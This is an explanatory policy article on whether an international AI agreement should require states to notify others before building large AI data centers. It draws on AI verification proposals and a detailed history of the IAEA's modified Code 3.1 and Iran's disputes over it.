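# Advance notification of planned AI data centers under an international agreement

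## AI data centers and the proposals to declare them

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings under one owner or operator, that houses chips specialized for artificial intelligence. Companies use these sites to train AI models and run them for users. Most proposals for international rules on AI would have states declare their large AI data centers to one another or to an inspectorate. Planning-stage notice is a narrower duty that would have a state declare a data center before building it. Nuclear inspection already includes a similar duty, modified Code 3.1, under which a state reports a nuclear facility once it has decided to build it.

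The largest AI data centers now draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates their size from satellite images and permits, covers 96 of them. Together they have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers alone, and 19.6 gigawatts of capacity when cooling and other overhead are included. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest site by IT power is Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. The largest by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

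The two rankings differ because the data centers use different chips. By Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2 about 1,180, so a state that declares only a data center's power has not declared its computing capacity. The word "site" is also somewhat imprecise, because Epoch AI sets no hard limit on the distance between the buildings of one data center (its rule of thumb is under 10 kilometers) and does not require them to share a network.

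Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, depends on data centers because training takes so much computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that training occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and that leading projects were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. AI also needs data and algorithms, but those can fit on a small disk. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that computing hardware is the easiest of the three inputs to control in a way that other states can check, because it is a physical asset.

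### What an agreement would limit

The rules that states might agree on vary widely. Baker and colleagues list options such as regular tests for dangerous capabilities, a halt on models that pose unmanageable risks, public disclosure of training runs, and limits on military models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty at the strict end of the range. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the upper limit.

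Whatever rule an agreement sets, a verifier has to know where the large clusters are. Scher and colleagues note that, with current technology, inspectors cannot tell whether anyone is misusing a set of chips until they have found them. A signal from the chip itself might one day help with this, but an owner can decline to install the software it requires.

A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. The time a cluster needs to reach a training limit is

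t = C / (N × r)

where C is the number of operations, N the number of H100-equivalents, and r the operations that each completes per second. The figures in the MIRI draft imply an r of about 10¹⁵, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak rate. Sixteen H100s then need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 needs less than three hours. At the capacity of Colossus 2 the answer is about 15 minutes, and a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times looser, would still take only ten or eleven days. Real training runs are less tidy than this, and few would spread evenly over a million chips. Still, an inspectorate that first hears of a very large site on the day it opens would have days or weeks to respond to a violation, and possibly much less.

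### Checking known sites and finding unknown ones

Baker and colleagues describe verification using two terms from computer security. A Prover tries to show compliance, and a Verifier checks it. Organizations that own or use large clusters first declare what they own and what they run on it. The Verifier then confirms that the declared uses of computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

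Each task has two subgoals. For declared uses, the Verifier checks whether the declaration is accurate (subgoal 1.A) and whether the declared activity follows the rules (1.B). For undeclared uses, the Verifier looks for unreported work on declared clusters (2.A) and for undeclared clusters, whether in a separate building or inside a known data center (2.B).

This scheme classifies uses of computing. Applying it to buildings requires a small adjustment, because the practical division is between checking declared clusters and finding undeclared ones. Subgoals 1.A, 1.B and 2.A all concern clusters that the Verifier already knows about, where it can post inspectors or attach instruments. Subgoal 2.B concerns undeclared sites, which the Verifier must first find.

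A state that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so, as Baker and colleagues point out, the whole regime detects violations roughly as often as its weakest part does. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared clusters but find only 30 percent of undeclared clusters, the regime would catch about 30 percent of violations, and better instruments at the declared clusters would not raise that number.

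Much of the research nevertheless concerns declared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they focus on keeping monitored chips within the rules and give less attention to new chips and hidden capacity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording all traffic in and out of a declared cluster, so that the owner can later prove which workloads produced it. The method serves subgoals 1.A and 2.A, and the paper places 2.B outside its scope. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats the detection of undeclared facilities as a critical challenge for any agreement that restricts frontier AI. Determining how small a site can be and still be detected from outside is itself difficult.

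### What the proposals ask states to declare

Early work was mostly about detection. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, described ten methods for catching unauthorized training runs and data centers. A state can use some of them alone, such as satellite imagery and customs data. Others need the suspected state's permission or special features in the chips. They wanted methods that could detect the "construction or operation" of a forbidden data center before a violator gained any meaningful advantage. Planning-stage notice rests on similar reasoning, but the paper treats construction as something for other states to discover and proposes no duty to announce it.

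Harack and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, sorted possible agreements into five types: transferring knowledge, transferring resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI. They judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. According to their executive summary, states would rely largely on their own intelligence to establish that declarations are complete, partly by watching one another's investments in computing and power infrastructure. The summary does not mention advance notice of planned sites.

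The MIRI draft is the most specific about dates, which makes it the best place to look for a planning-stage duty. Its main reporting duties are these:

| What a state reports | When |
|---|---|
| A register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type, quantity and connections of their chips | Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, with an update at least every 90 days |
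| A planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad | At least 14 days before the transfer, which also needs approval |
| A training run above 10²² operations | Before the run begins |

Two of the three duties that Scher and colleagues propose require advance notice, which covers shipments and training runs. Their articles on training and on chips do not extend it to buildings, although they expect some construction because states may have to add data center capacity to bring scattered chips together. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text published on the website If Anyone Builds It, has the same register and the same 14-day period, and it also requires no notice of planned sites. Its closest provision is the article on whistleblowers, which protects people who report "planned violations", including undeclared data centers. This helps with sites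 that a state means to hide, but not with sites that it would eventually have declared.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the full agreement. In its second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. They would also notify each other before major training runs, but again not before building data centers. This omission is a little odd because one of the precedents they cite is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their capital ships and also agreed to notify one another when they replaced them.

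Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison covers these three proposals, the framework by Baker and colleagues, and four more. The four, all from 2025, are Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Seven of the eight include some form of registry of chip locations, but only the MIRI draft would consolidate chips into monitored facilities. Six rely on satellites to find hidden capacity. None of the comparison's tables has a category for notice of construction, and in the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, most existing capacity comes under control through declarations that states make when they join. The categories are broad (one proposal lists up to a hundred separate measures), so a minor clause on construction could fall under another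 heading. Still, planning-stage notice does not appear to be a main element of any of the eight.

No international agreement known to be in force in December 2026 obliges a state to announce an AI data center before building it. Two of the instruments signed that year have other purposes. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish an intergovernmental AI body headquartered in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. In November, the United States, the United Kingdom, India, the United Arab Emirates and six other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is aimed at the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. China did not sign the declaration, so even a notification requirement in it would not bind the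 two leading AI powers to each other.

American policy currently leans toward building faster. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed in September on safety standards that include independent audits, but the accord is voluntary and domestic. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump supports rapid expansion of data centers despite concern in nearby communities. A duty to notify foreign governments of each large project would have to win acceptance in this political climate.

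### What notice at the planning stage could add

What, then, does a notice given at the planning stage add to one given when a site opens?

There is a reasonable case that advance notification of planned data centers adds very little. A data center without chips cannot train anything, and the supply of chips is unusually easy to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They argue that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, the search for hidden capacity would be necessary only once, when the agreement began. On this view, the MIRI draft already ties notice to the right event, the movement of chips. Because no chips may move without notice and approval, the inspectorate learns of a new site at least 14 days before its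 first chips arrive.

The argument holds only to the extent that chip tracking works. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million existing AI chips have no traceable owner. If each has about the computing power of one H100, together they nearly match the capacity of Colossus 2. Those chips could go into a new building without passing any checkpoint. Tracking would also have to work between rivals who suspect each other of cheating on it, which is reason enough to want a second source of evidence that does not depend on the chip supply.

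Fourteen days is also too short for some of what inspectors might want. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within about 12 hours, and states should avoid mixing AI chips with other computers in the same facility. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspections become much harder when an AI data center is on a military installation, and Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. Owners settle these matters when they choose a site and design the building. By the time the chips are on their way, the facility is finished, and the only options are to move it or accept the problem. Earlier notice would also let the builder leave room for monitoring equipment, which is probably cheaper than fitting it afterwards, though Baker and colleagues think some of it could be added to existing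 hardware.

The other possible gain concerns undeclared sites. A state that intends to hide a data center will not send a notice about it, but a planning-stage duty would make that failure a violation earlier. Suppose satellite images show a large building with heavy cooling equipment and a new substation, and no party has declared it. If the duty to declare begins with the chips, the state can answer that the site is unfinished and no declaration is due, which may well be true. Under a planning-stage duty, the missing notice is already a breach, and other states can demand an explanation while the building is still empty.

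## The nuclear rule that requires notice of a decision to build

Since 1992, nuclear inspectors have worked with a rule that requires notice of a new facility at the planning stage. The previous rule tied notice to the arrival of nuclear material, much as the MIRI draft ties notice to the movement of chips, so the reasons for the change are directly relevant to data centers.

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, each member state without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that the state does not divert its declared nuclear material to weapons. These agreements follow a model that the agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, approved in 1971. The state and the IAEA also write a second document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which contains the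 practical details and most of the deadlines.

### Article 42 and the 180-day deadline

Article 42 contains the basic duty to report new facilities. Iran's agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), uses the standard wording. The state must provide design information on a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", within time limits that the Subsidiary Arrangements set. Design information includes the facility's purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the flow of nuclear material through it, and the procedures for accounting for that material.

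Taken alone, "as early as possible" could mean the day a government picks a site or the month before the fuel arrives. The deadline therefore depends almost entirely on the Subsidiary Arrangements. Article 39 allows the state and the IAEA to change these by agreement without amending the treaty, which is how the IAEA could later tighten the deadline.

Until 1992 the standard deadline, known as Code 3.1, was lenient. A state had to submit a completed questionnaire on a new facility "normally not later than 180 days" before it was due to first receive nuclear material. In practice states gave 30 to 180 days' notice, according to a Board paper reprinted in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written at two American national laboratories.

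The 180 days count back from an event that the state schedules. A government could spend years building an enrichment plant, finish it and leave it empty without breaking the rule, even if it never intended to declare the plant. Rosenthal and colleagues call the result a "legally" unreported facility. The rule made more sense when it was written. Its drafters saw getting nuclear material as the main obstacle to building a weapon, so they designed the system to track material, and half a year seemed enough time to check a design and plan inspections. The argument that chip tracking makes notice of data centers unnecessary likewise assumes that it is enough to track the main input.

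### Natanz

Iran's enrichment site at Natanz is the best-known example of what the old rule allowed. Arms Control Today reported that an Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002. The following month, the IAEA's Director General asked Iran's vice president whether the reports were true. They agreed on a visit, which was first planned for October but took place in February 2003.

During that visit Iran declared two plants at Natanz for the first time, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). One was a nearly complete pilot plant, where workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned casings for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The other, also under construction, was to hold over 50,000 centrifuges.

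Iran clearly had not broken the 180-day rule with the large plant. It planned to bring in the first centrifuges in early 2005, so notice could hardly have been due before the middle of 2004, almost two years after the opposition group had exposed the site. The pilot plant is a closer case. Iran expected to start it in June 2003, and if the first tests were to use uranium, notice would have been due around December 2002, some two months before the declaration. But the rule required 180 days only "normally", and the IAEA had long tolerated shorter notice.

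The IAEA did not treat Iran's silence about the construction of two enrichment plants as a violation. Its June 2003 report lists five failures, and the secret construction is not among them. The failures concern about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium that Iran imported in 1991 without reporting it, the places that stored and processed the uranium, and late information on waste stores and two existing facilities.

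Although Iran had not disclosed everything, in 2000 it declared a uranium conversion plant at Esfahan that was still under construction three years later. Under the old rule a state could announce one plant early and say nothing about another, so inspectors could learn little from an early announcement about what else the state was building.

The Board had replaced the 180-day rule ten years before the Natanz revelations, but Iran had not adopted the replacement. Its original Subsidiary Arrangements, from 1976, stayed in force until 26 February 2003, when Iran accepted the new text in a letter sent days after the Director General's visit.

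### The Board's decision of 1992

The new rule is usually traced to Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large hidden weapons program in a country that the IAEA had been inspecting. Some of the secret plants, such as Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya, already contained nuclear material, and Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement by hiding them. Others, such as Ash Sharqat and Al Furat, were well into construction but held none yet. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that Iraq had no firm obligation to report these until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

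The discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program explains the timing of the rule. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, called for stronger safeguards immediately afterward, and the agency's staff put a proposal on design information to its Board in November 1991. The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) describes the main aim of the wider reform as improving detection of undeclared activities.

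Iraq probably gave governments the political will to make a change that inspectors already had practical reasons to want. The Board paper on design information does not mention Iraq. It says that notice of 30 to 180 days had proved far too short for preparing inspections, which would be a problem even if no state ever cheated. It also notes that a number of states were already supplying information in stages as their designs developed. And Iraq, which was breaking the old rule at Al Tarmiya, might well have broken a stricter one at Ash Sharqat.

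Several governments had doubts. Germany, supported by Canada, Cuba and Egypt, argued that it would be hard to tell at the start of a project which information was relevant. Bulgaria noted that foreign firms sometimes help to design a plant, and that the state would need their consent to pass on their information. India and Zaire thought that information from the earliest stages was too trivial and too expensive to collect, and other developing countries also worried about the cost. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested a compromise much like the final text, in which states would report in stages, with a preliminary questionnaire before construction.

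The proposal was not going to apply to any of the five nuclear-weapon states. Four of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia) fully endorsed it, and China did not comment.

The Board approved the change in February 1992 by calling on states to provide the information and asking them to adapt their Subsidiary Arrangements where necessary. The decision did not itself amend any existing arrangements, so the IAEA had to begin consulting member states about amending them, and Iran could remain under the old deadline for another eleven years.

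### The modified text, stage by stage

The current wording is in the model that the IAEA uses for these documents, the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (1974), on a page revised in July 1992. For a new facility, modified Code 3.1 replaces the single deadline with a series:

| What the state provides | When |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design information | As soon as it decides to construct or to authorize construction, whichever is earlier |
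| Further design information | As the design develops, early in the phases of project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning |
| A completed questionnaire based on preliminary construction plans | As early as possible, and at least 180 days before construction starts |
| A completed questionnaire based on the facility "as-built" | As early as possible, and at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives |
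| Information on a proposed significant change to an existing facility | As soon as it decides to modify the facility |
| Information on the change as actually made | As soon as possible after completing it |

The fourth row contains the old deadline, which now applies to the last report before operation instead of the first. The third row is new and probably the most demanding for a builder in a hurry, because the state has to submit a full questionnaire six months before work begins. Changes too minor for the last two rows can wait until the next routine report on nuclear material.

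The first notice contains much less information. At the project definition stage, the Board paper calls for the facility's identity, general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location. The state adds whatever it already knows about the layout of the main equipment and the form and flow of nuclear material. This partly answers Germany's objection, since a government that has decided to build a reactor presumably knows its approximate size and location.

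The phrase "to construct or to authorize construction" appears to cover both a government that builds a plant itself and one that licenses someone else to build it. The second case matters more for data centers because private companies own most of them. The model does not define "decision," and governments rarely decide on a large project in a single step.

Under notes attached to the code, a state that cannot provide all the required information on time may agree with the IAEA on a later date for completing it. This option covers the questionnaires and information on modifications, but not the preliminary notice, so a state must report its decision to build even if the design is unfinished.

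Under another note, the IAEA treats plants already under construction when a safeguards agreement enters into force as existing facilities, and the state must submit a completed questionnaire for them within 60 days. Without this provision, a state could start building just before joining and argue that the deadline for notice had passed. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, and it would matter more because many large data centers would be under construction when the agreement took effect.

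Modified Code 3.1 still does not require notice of every decision to build. For smaller users of nuclear material, which the agreements call "locations outside facilities", notice is due only 180 days before the material arrives. When it is unclear which category a planned site falls into, the state should consult the IAEA no later than the decision to build or to use nuclear material there. Some sites relevant to a nuclear program are not covered at all. In 2003 Iran was building a plant at Arak to produce heavy water, which certain reactors need, and a workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge components. Neither counted as a nuclear facility, so Iran would not have had to report them even under the new rule.

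### What inspectors gain from early notice

The most practical benefit is that inspectors can influence the design. According to the Board paper, changes are easiest during the preliminary design phase, when the builder can still leave room for monitoring equipment or arrange the plant so that its material is easier to measure. The IAEA also gains time to develop inspection methods for an unfamiliar type of plant, budget for the work, and agree with the operator on when to install instruments.

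Early notice also lets inspectors see parts of a building that concrete and equipment will later cover. Rosenthal and colleagues note that a plant within 30 to 180 days of receiving material is often too far along for anyone to check such details. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) says that visits to an unfinished Iranian reactor would help ensure that nobody built in a route for diverting material.

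The extra time can amount to years. In May 2003, just over two months after accepting modified Code 3.1, Iran told the IAEA that it planned to build a fuel manufacturing plant at Esfahan. It intended to start construction that year, commission the plant in 2006 and begin operating it in 2007. Under the old rule, Iran probably would not have had to give notice until mid-2005 at the earliest, so the change gave inspectors at least two more years. In the same letter, Iran announced a heavy water research reactor at Arak, where it planned to start work in 2004.

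A less tangible benefit is that early notice helps clarify a state's intentions. One stated aim of the 1991 proposal was to remove any ambiguity about whether a state meant to place a new plant under inspection. Where modified Code 3.1 applies, a government can no longer answer questions about a half-built plant by saying that its declaration is not yet due. A planning-stage duty would have the same advantage for data centers. Somebody still has to find an undeclared plant, however, and an opposition group revealed the one at Natanz.

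Iran's recent case gives some idea of what inspectors lose without the rule. Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021, and according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), inspectors have received no early design information on any of the new reactors Iran has publicly announced. They know about these plans from official statements and the website of Iran's atomic energy organization, but they lack the technical detail and a basis for visiting the sites.

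### Which states the rule binds

Nearly all states with significant nuclear programs and a standard safeguards agreement have adopted modified Code 3.1. In June 2026 the IAEA described Iran as the only one not implementing it. Iran disputes that it is bound by the code.

Of all 186 NPT parties without nuclear weapons, at most about 99, or slightly more than half, could have been subject to the new rule around March 2009. That month the IAEA's legal adviser said that more than 60 states with small quantities protocols, which suspend most inspection procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material, were not yet bound by a similar provision. Those states still had an older version of the protocol. Another 27 parties had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. These figures are old, and the gap is less serious than it looks because most of the states outside the rule had nothing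 to declare. It could still matter if one of them decided to build its first reactor.

The remaining exceptions are more serious. The Board addressed its decision only to states with comprehensive agreements, which leaves out the five nuclear-weapon states. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the NPT does not require the United States, Russia, China, France or the United Kingdom to have a safeguards agreement, although each has a voluntary one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at specified sites or on specified items. Rosenthal and colleagues place North Korea in the same group.

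Modified Code 3.1 is therefore a good precedent for how to write a planning-stage duty, but a much weaker one for persuading great powers to accept it. The United States and China, whose participation would matter most in an AI agreement, have never had to give the IAEA this kind of notice for their nuclear programs as a whole. Belgium raised the problem during the Board's debate, saying it hoped the new measures would apply universally. Other states without nuclear weapons made the same complaint throughout the negotiations of the 1990s.

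## Iran's dispute over early notice, 2003 to 2026

In 2003 Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires states to report nuclear facilities at the planning stage, and it has since stopped applying the rule twice. The IAEA maintains that the rule has bound Iran continuously since 2003, while Iran maintains that it may return to the older 180-day rule. The dispute is the best available evidence of what happens when a state no longer wants to be bound by a planning-stage duty.

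By the dates in IAEA reports, Iran has applied the rule for roughly nine of the nearly 24 years since it accepted it. Its reasons have changed along the way:

| Period | Rule Iran applied | Iran's reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 to March 2007 | Modified Code 3.1 | It had accepted the new text by letter |
| March 2007 to January 2016 | The 180-day rule of 1976 | Its parliament had not ratified the new text |
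| January 2016 to February 2021 | Modified Code 3.1 | It was a voluntary step under the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Since February 2021 | The 180-day rule of 1976 | Other parties had broken the deal |

### The reversal of 2007

Iran accepted the rule by letter on 26 February 2003, under heavy pressure after the exposure of Natanz. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006 over undeclared nuclear work. In December the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and it repeated the demand in another resolution on 24 March 2007.

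Five days after that resolution, Iran told the IAEA that it had "suspended" modified Code 3.1. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iran explained that it had accepted the rule in 2003 but that its parliament had not yet ratified it, so it would "revert" to the 1976 text. Iran gave a legal reason, but the timing suggests retaliation. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* notes that Iran has reduced its openness after international criticism on other occasions.

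The IAEA asked Iran the next day to reconsider, and in May it set out two objections. The first was that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, the state and the IAEA can change the Subsidiary Arrangements only by agreement. The second was that the safeguards agreement contains no mechanism for suspending a provision that both sides have accepted. The second objection relies on the agreement's silence, but it is reasonable, because the requirement of consent would have no effect if a state could suspend a provision indefinitely whenever it liked.

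### Arak and Darkhovin

The first practical consequence came within about two weeks. On 13 April 2007, Iran refused to let IAEA inspectors visit the heavy water research reactor it was building at Arak to check the design information it had already provided. Iran argued that the old rule now applied, that the reactor was still "far beyond receiving nuclear material", and that a visit at such an early stage was not justified.

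This is probably the weakest of Iran's arguments. Code 3.1 governs when a state must hand over design information. The right to verify that information comes from Article 48 of the safeguards agreement, and the IAEA regards it as a continuing right that does not depend on the stage of construction. Even if Iran could choose a later deadline for future notices, it had already submitted the Arak design.

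The refusal left inspectors with satellite images, which showed that construction was continuing but not what was going into the building. Inspectors particularly wanted to follow the construction of hot cells, shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, because a state can use large ones to separate plutonium. Iran later let inspectors in from time to time, including in November 2009.

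Iran and the IAEA disagreed over whether Iran had to give early notice of its planned power reactor at Darkhovin. Under the modified rule, a preliminary notice is due once a government decides to build, and Iranian officials had said publicly that their government had made that decision. The IAEA asked for design information in December 2007 and received it in September 2009. Iran described a 360-megawatt pressurized water reactor, with construction to start in 2011 and commissioning in 2015. It presented the submission as a gesture of cooperation that no rule required.

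Given those dates, the old rule would not have required notice until about 2014. Iran's notice was therefore at least 21 months late by the IAEA's interpretation and about five years early by Iran's. Plans this early can also be unreliable. The reactor, which Iran now calls the Karun plant, was still in early construction in February 2026.

### The Legal Adviser's opinion

In March 2009, in answer to a question before the Board, the IAEA's Legal Adviser gave an opinion on Iran's failure to provide information and its refusal of visits, and reached a different legal conclusion on each.

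Iran's failure to update the Arak design and to declare Darkhovin was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the Legal Adviser found it difficult to conclude that following the old 180-day rule breached the safeguards agreement "as such". Article 42 of the agreement is broadly worded, and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it for some 22 years before the Board changed the rule in 1992. The agreement's wording had not changed since then, so following the old rule in 2007 could hardly violate it.

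Iran's refusal to allow visits at Arak was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself, which contains the right to verify. Keeping inspectors out of a plant Iran had declared was therefore legally more serious than failing to declare one it had decided to build, even though the 1992 reform was meant to make states disclose such plans.

The Legal Adviser's opinion was arguably too lenient. Article 42 leaves the time limits to the Subsidiary Arrangements, so a state that misses a limit could be said to violate Article 42 as well. Ford, a former US envoy for nuclear nonproliferation, takes roughly this view in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (2012), counting Iran's refusal to follow modified Code 3.1 as one more breach of its safeguards obligations. This reading fits the text of the agreement somewhat better, though the Legal Adviser's is closer to how the IAEA had applied it.

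The Legal Adviser also concluded that a violation has no automatic consequences. "Non-compliance" has no special definition in safeguards agreements and does not oblige the Board to act. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the Board may report the matter to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Before deciding on a response, the Board must consider how much assurance inspections have already provided and give Iran every reasonable opportunity to provide more.

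Ford disagrees on this point too. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, and Ford argues that the agency broke the Statute for about two years by waiting until February 2006 to report Iran. Whichever reading is right, the Board has acted as the Legal Adviser described.

### Fordow

The dispute became much more important on 21 September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA that it was building a third enrichment plant, in addition to the two at Natanz. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and France revealed the plant publicly. It was at Fordow, about 20 kilometers north of Qom.

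Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October, and Iran gave them access to every area. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), the plant was at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Workers had put pipes, cables and mounting pads in place but had not yet brought in any centrifuges. Iran planned to start operating the plant in 2011.

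President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". Under the old rule he was probably right. For a start in 2011, notice would have been due in late 2010 or early 2011, and Iran declared the plant more than a year before that. The old rule had left the same loophole open at Natanz. Peter Crail, an analyst quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom*, noted that the IAEA had now rejected it.

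Under the modified rule, whether Iran had given notice on time depended on when it had decided to build. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007, a few months after its reversal. According to Iran, its atomic energy organization had wanted a backup for Natanz, which was under threat of military attack, and had received one of several protected sites that another state body had already prepared.

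The IAEA had evidence of an earlier date. Commercial satellite images showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several member states alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. If those states were right, Iran decided to build the plant while it still accepted modified Code 3.1, and its argument about suspending the rule would not help it.

Satellite images can show digging but not its purpose, and Iran says workers first dug the site for another purpose, so the images do not settle when Iran decided to build the facility. The IAEA asked to interview the project manager and the designers and to see the original engineering drawings, because only evidence of this kind could establish that date. It found Iran at fault without establishing the date, because even by Iran's own account notice came about two years late.

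In 2003 the IAEA had not been able to treat Iran's secret construction of two enrichment plants at Natanz as a violation. By 2009 it could treat such secrecy as one, and its Board did so that November in a resolution that the United Nations (2009) circulated. Keeping to the Legal Adviser's category, the Board found Iran's silence inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements but did not declare a breach of the safeguards agreement on that ground.

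It is hard to say how much this legal finding mattered. The rule deprived Iran of a simple defense, but several member states had given the IAEA detailed information on the plant's design, and the three leaders would surely have denounced a secret enrichment plant whichever version of Code 3.1 applied.

Elbaradei told the Board in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei* that the late notice also reduced confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants under construction. Iran told inspectors that there were none and that it would report future plants according to its "obligations", without saying which rule it meant. Ford writes that over the next few years Iranian officials announced plans for ten more enrichment plants and four or five research reactors, but would not tell the IAEA whether the government had decided to build any of them. This made it hard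 for inspectors to tell whether the announcements were real building plans or political statements.

### Whether the rule binds Iran

Two scholars covered most of the legal arguments in a short exchange after Fordow was exposed. Acton (2009) argued in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that modified Code 3.1 had bound Iran since February 2003. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, replied in March 2010 that the modified code may never have been legally binding.

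Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focused on Iran's claim that the rule needed parliamentary ratification. States do not submit Subsidiary Arrangements to their parliaments, and Iran had not submitted its original ones of 1976. It had also agreed to several changes to them as the plant at Natanz grew, without asking parliament to vote on any. One was probably the new inspection scheme for Natanz, including unannounced visits, that Iran accepted on 22 March 2007. A week later, Iran cited the lack of ratification as its reason for abandoning modified Code 3.1.

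The claim may partly come from confusion with the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, but has never brought it into force. The lack of ratification is a real legal obstacle for the protocol, but Acton points out that the request to adopt modified Code 3.1 has nothing to do with the protocol.

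Joyner's argument goes further than Iran's. Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, summarizes it as the claim that Subsidiary Arrangements may have a "non-binding legal character". Ford, who is openly hostile to this position, reconstructs two grounds for it. The first is that the arrangements are not ordinary treaties that a state ratifies. The second is that the parties presumably did not intend them to bind in the same way as the safeguards agreement, because they take effect by a simpler procedure. Joyner was not defending Iran's conduct, which both scholars found worrying, and he accepted that his reading would have troubling consequences for the inspection system.

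Ford replies that parts of the safeguards agreement make little sense if the Subsidiary Arrangements are optional. The agreement leaves a great deal to the arrangements, including the deadlines for design information, the records that a plant must keep, the points where inspectors may enter and the treatment of lost material. It even allows them to override its own text on the languages a state may use in its reports. Ford thinks the arrangements need no separate ratification, because Iran's parliament approved the whole procedure when it ratified the agreement in 1974. Persbo also thinks that the arrangements are part of the agreement, which would not be meaningful without them, but he considers it debatable whether Iran has met its obligations.

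Joyner's position is more consistent than Iran's, but it is unclear whether it would help Iran. Iran treats the 1976 text as binding but not the 2003 change, although it adopted both without a parliamentary vote. If neither is binding, the 180-day rule also disappears, leaving only the duty in Article 42 to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. Iran would then have to explain why September 2009 was the earliest possible moment to report a plant it had been building since 2007.

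On balance, the case that modified Code 3.1 binds Iran is much stronger than the case that it does not. Iran's better defense is the Legal Adviser's narrower point that breaking the rule does not necessarily violate the treaty.

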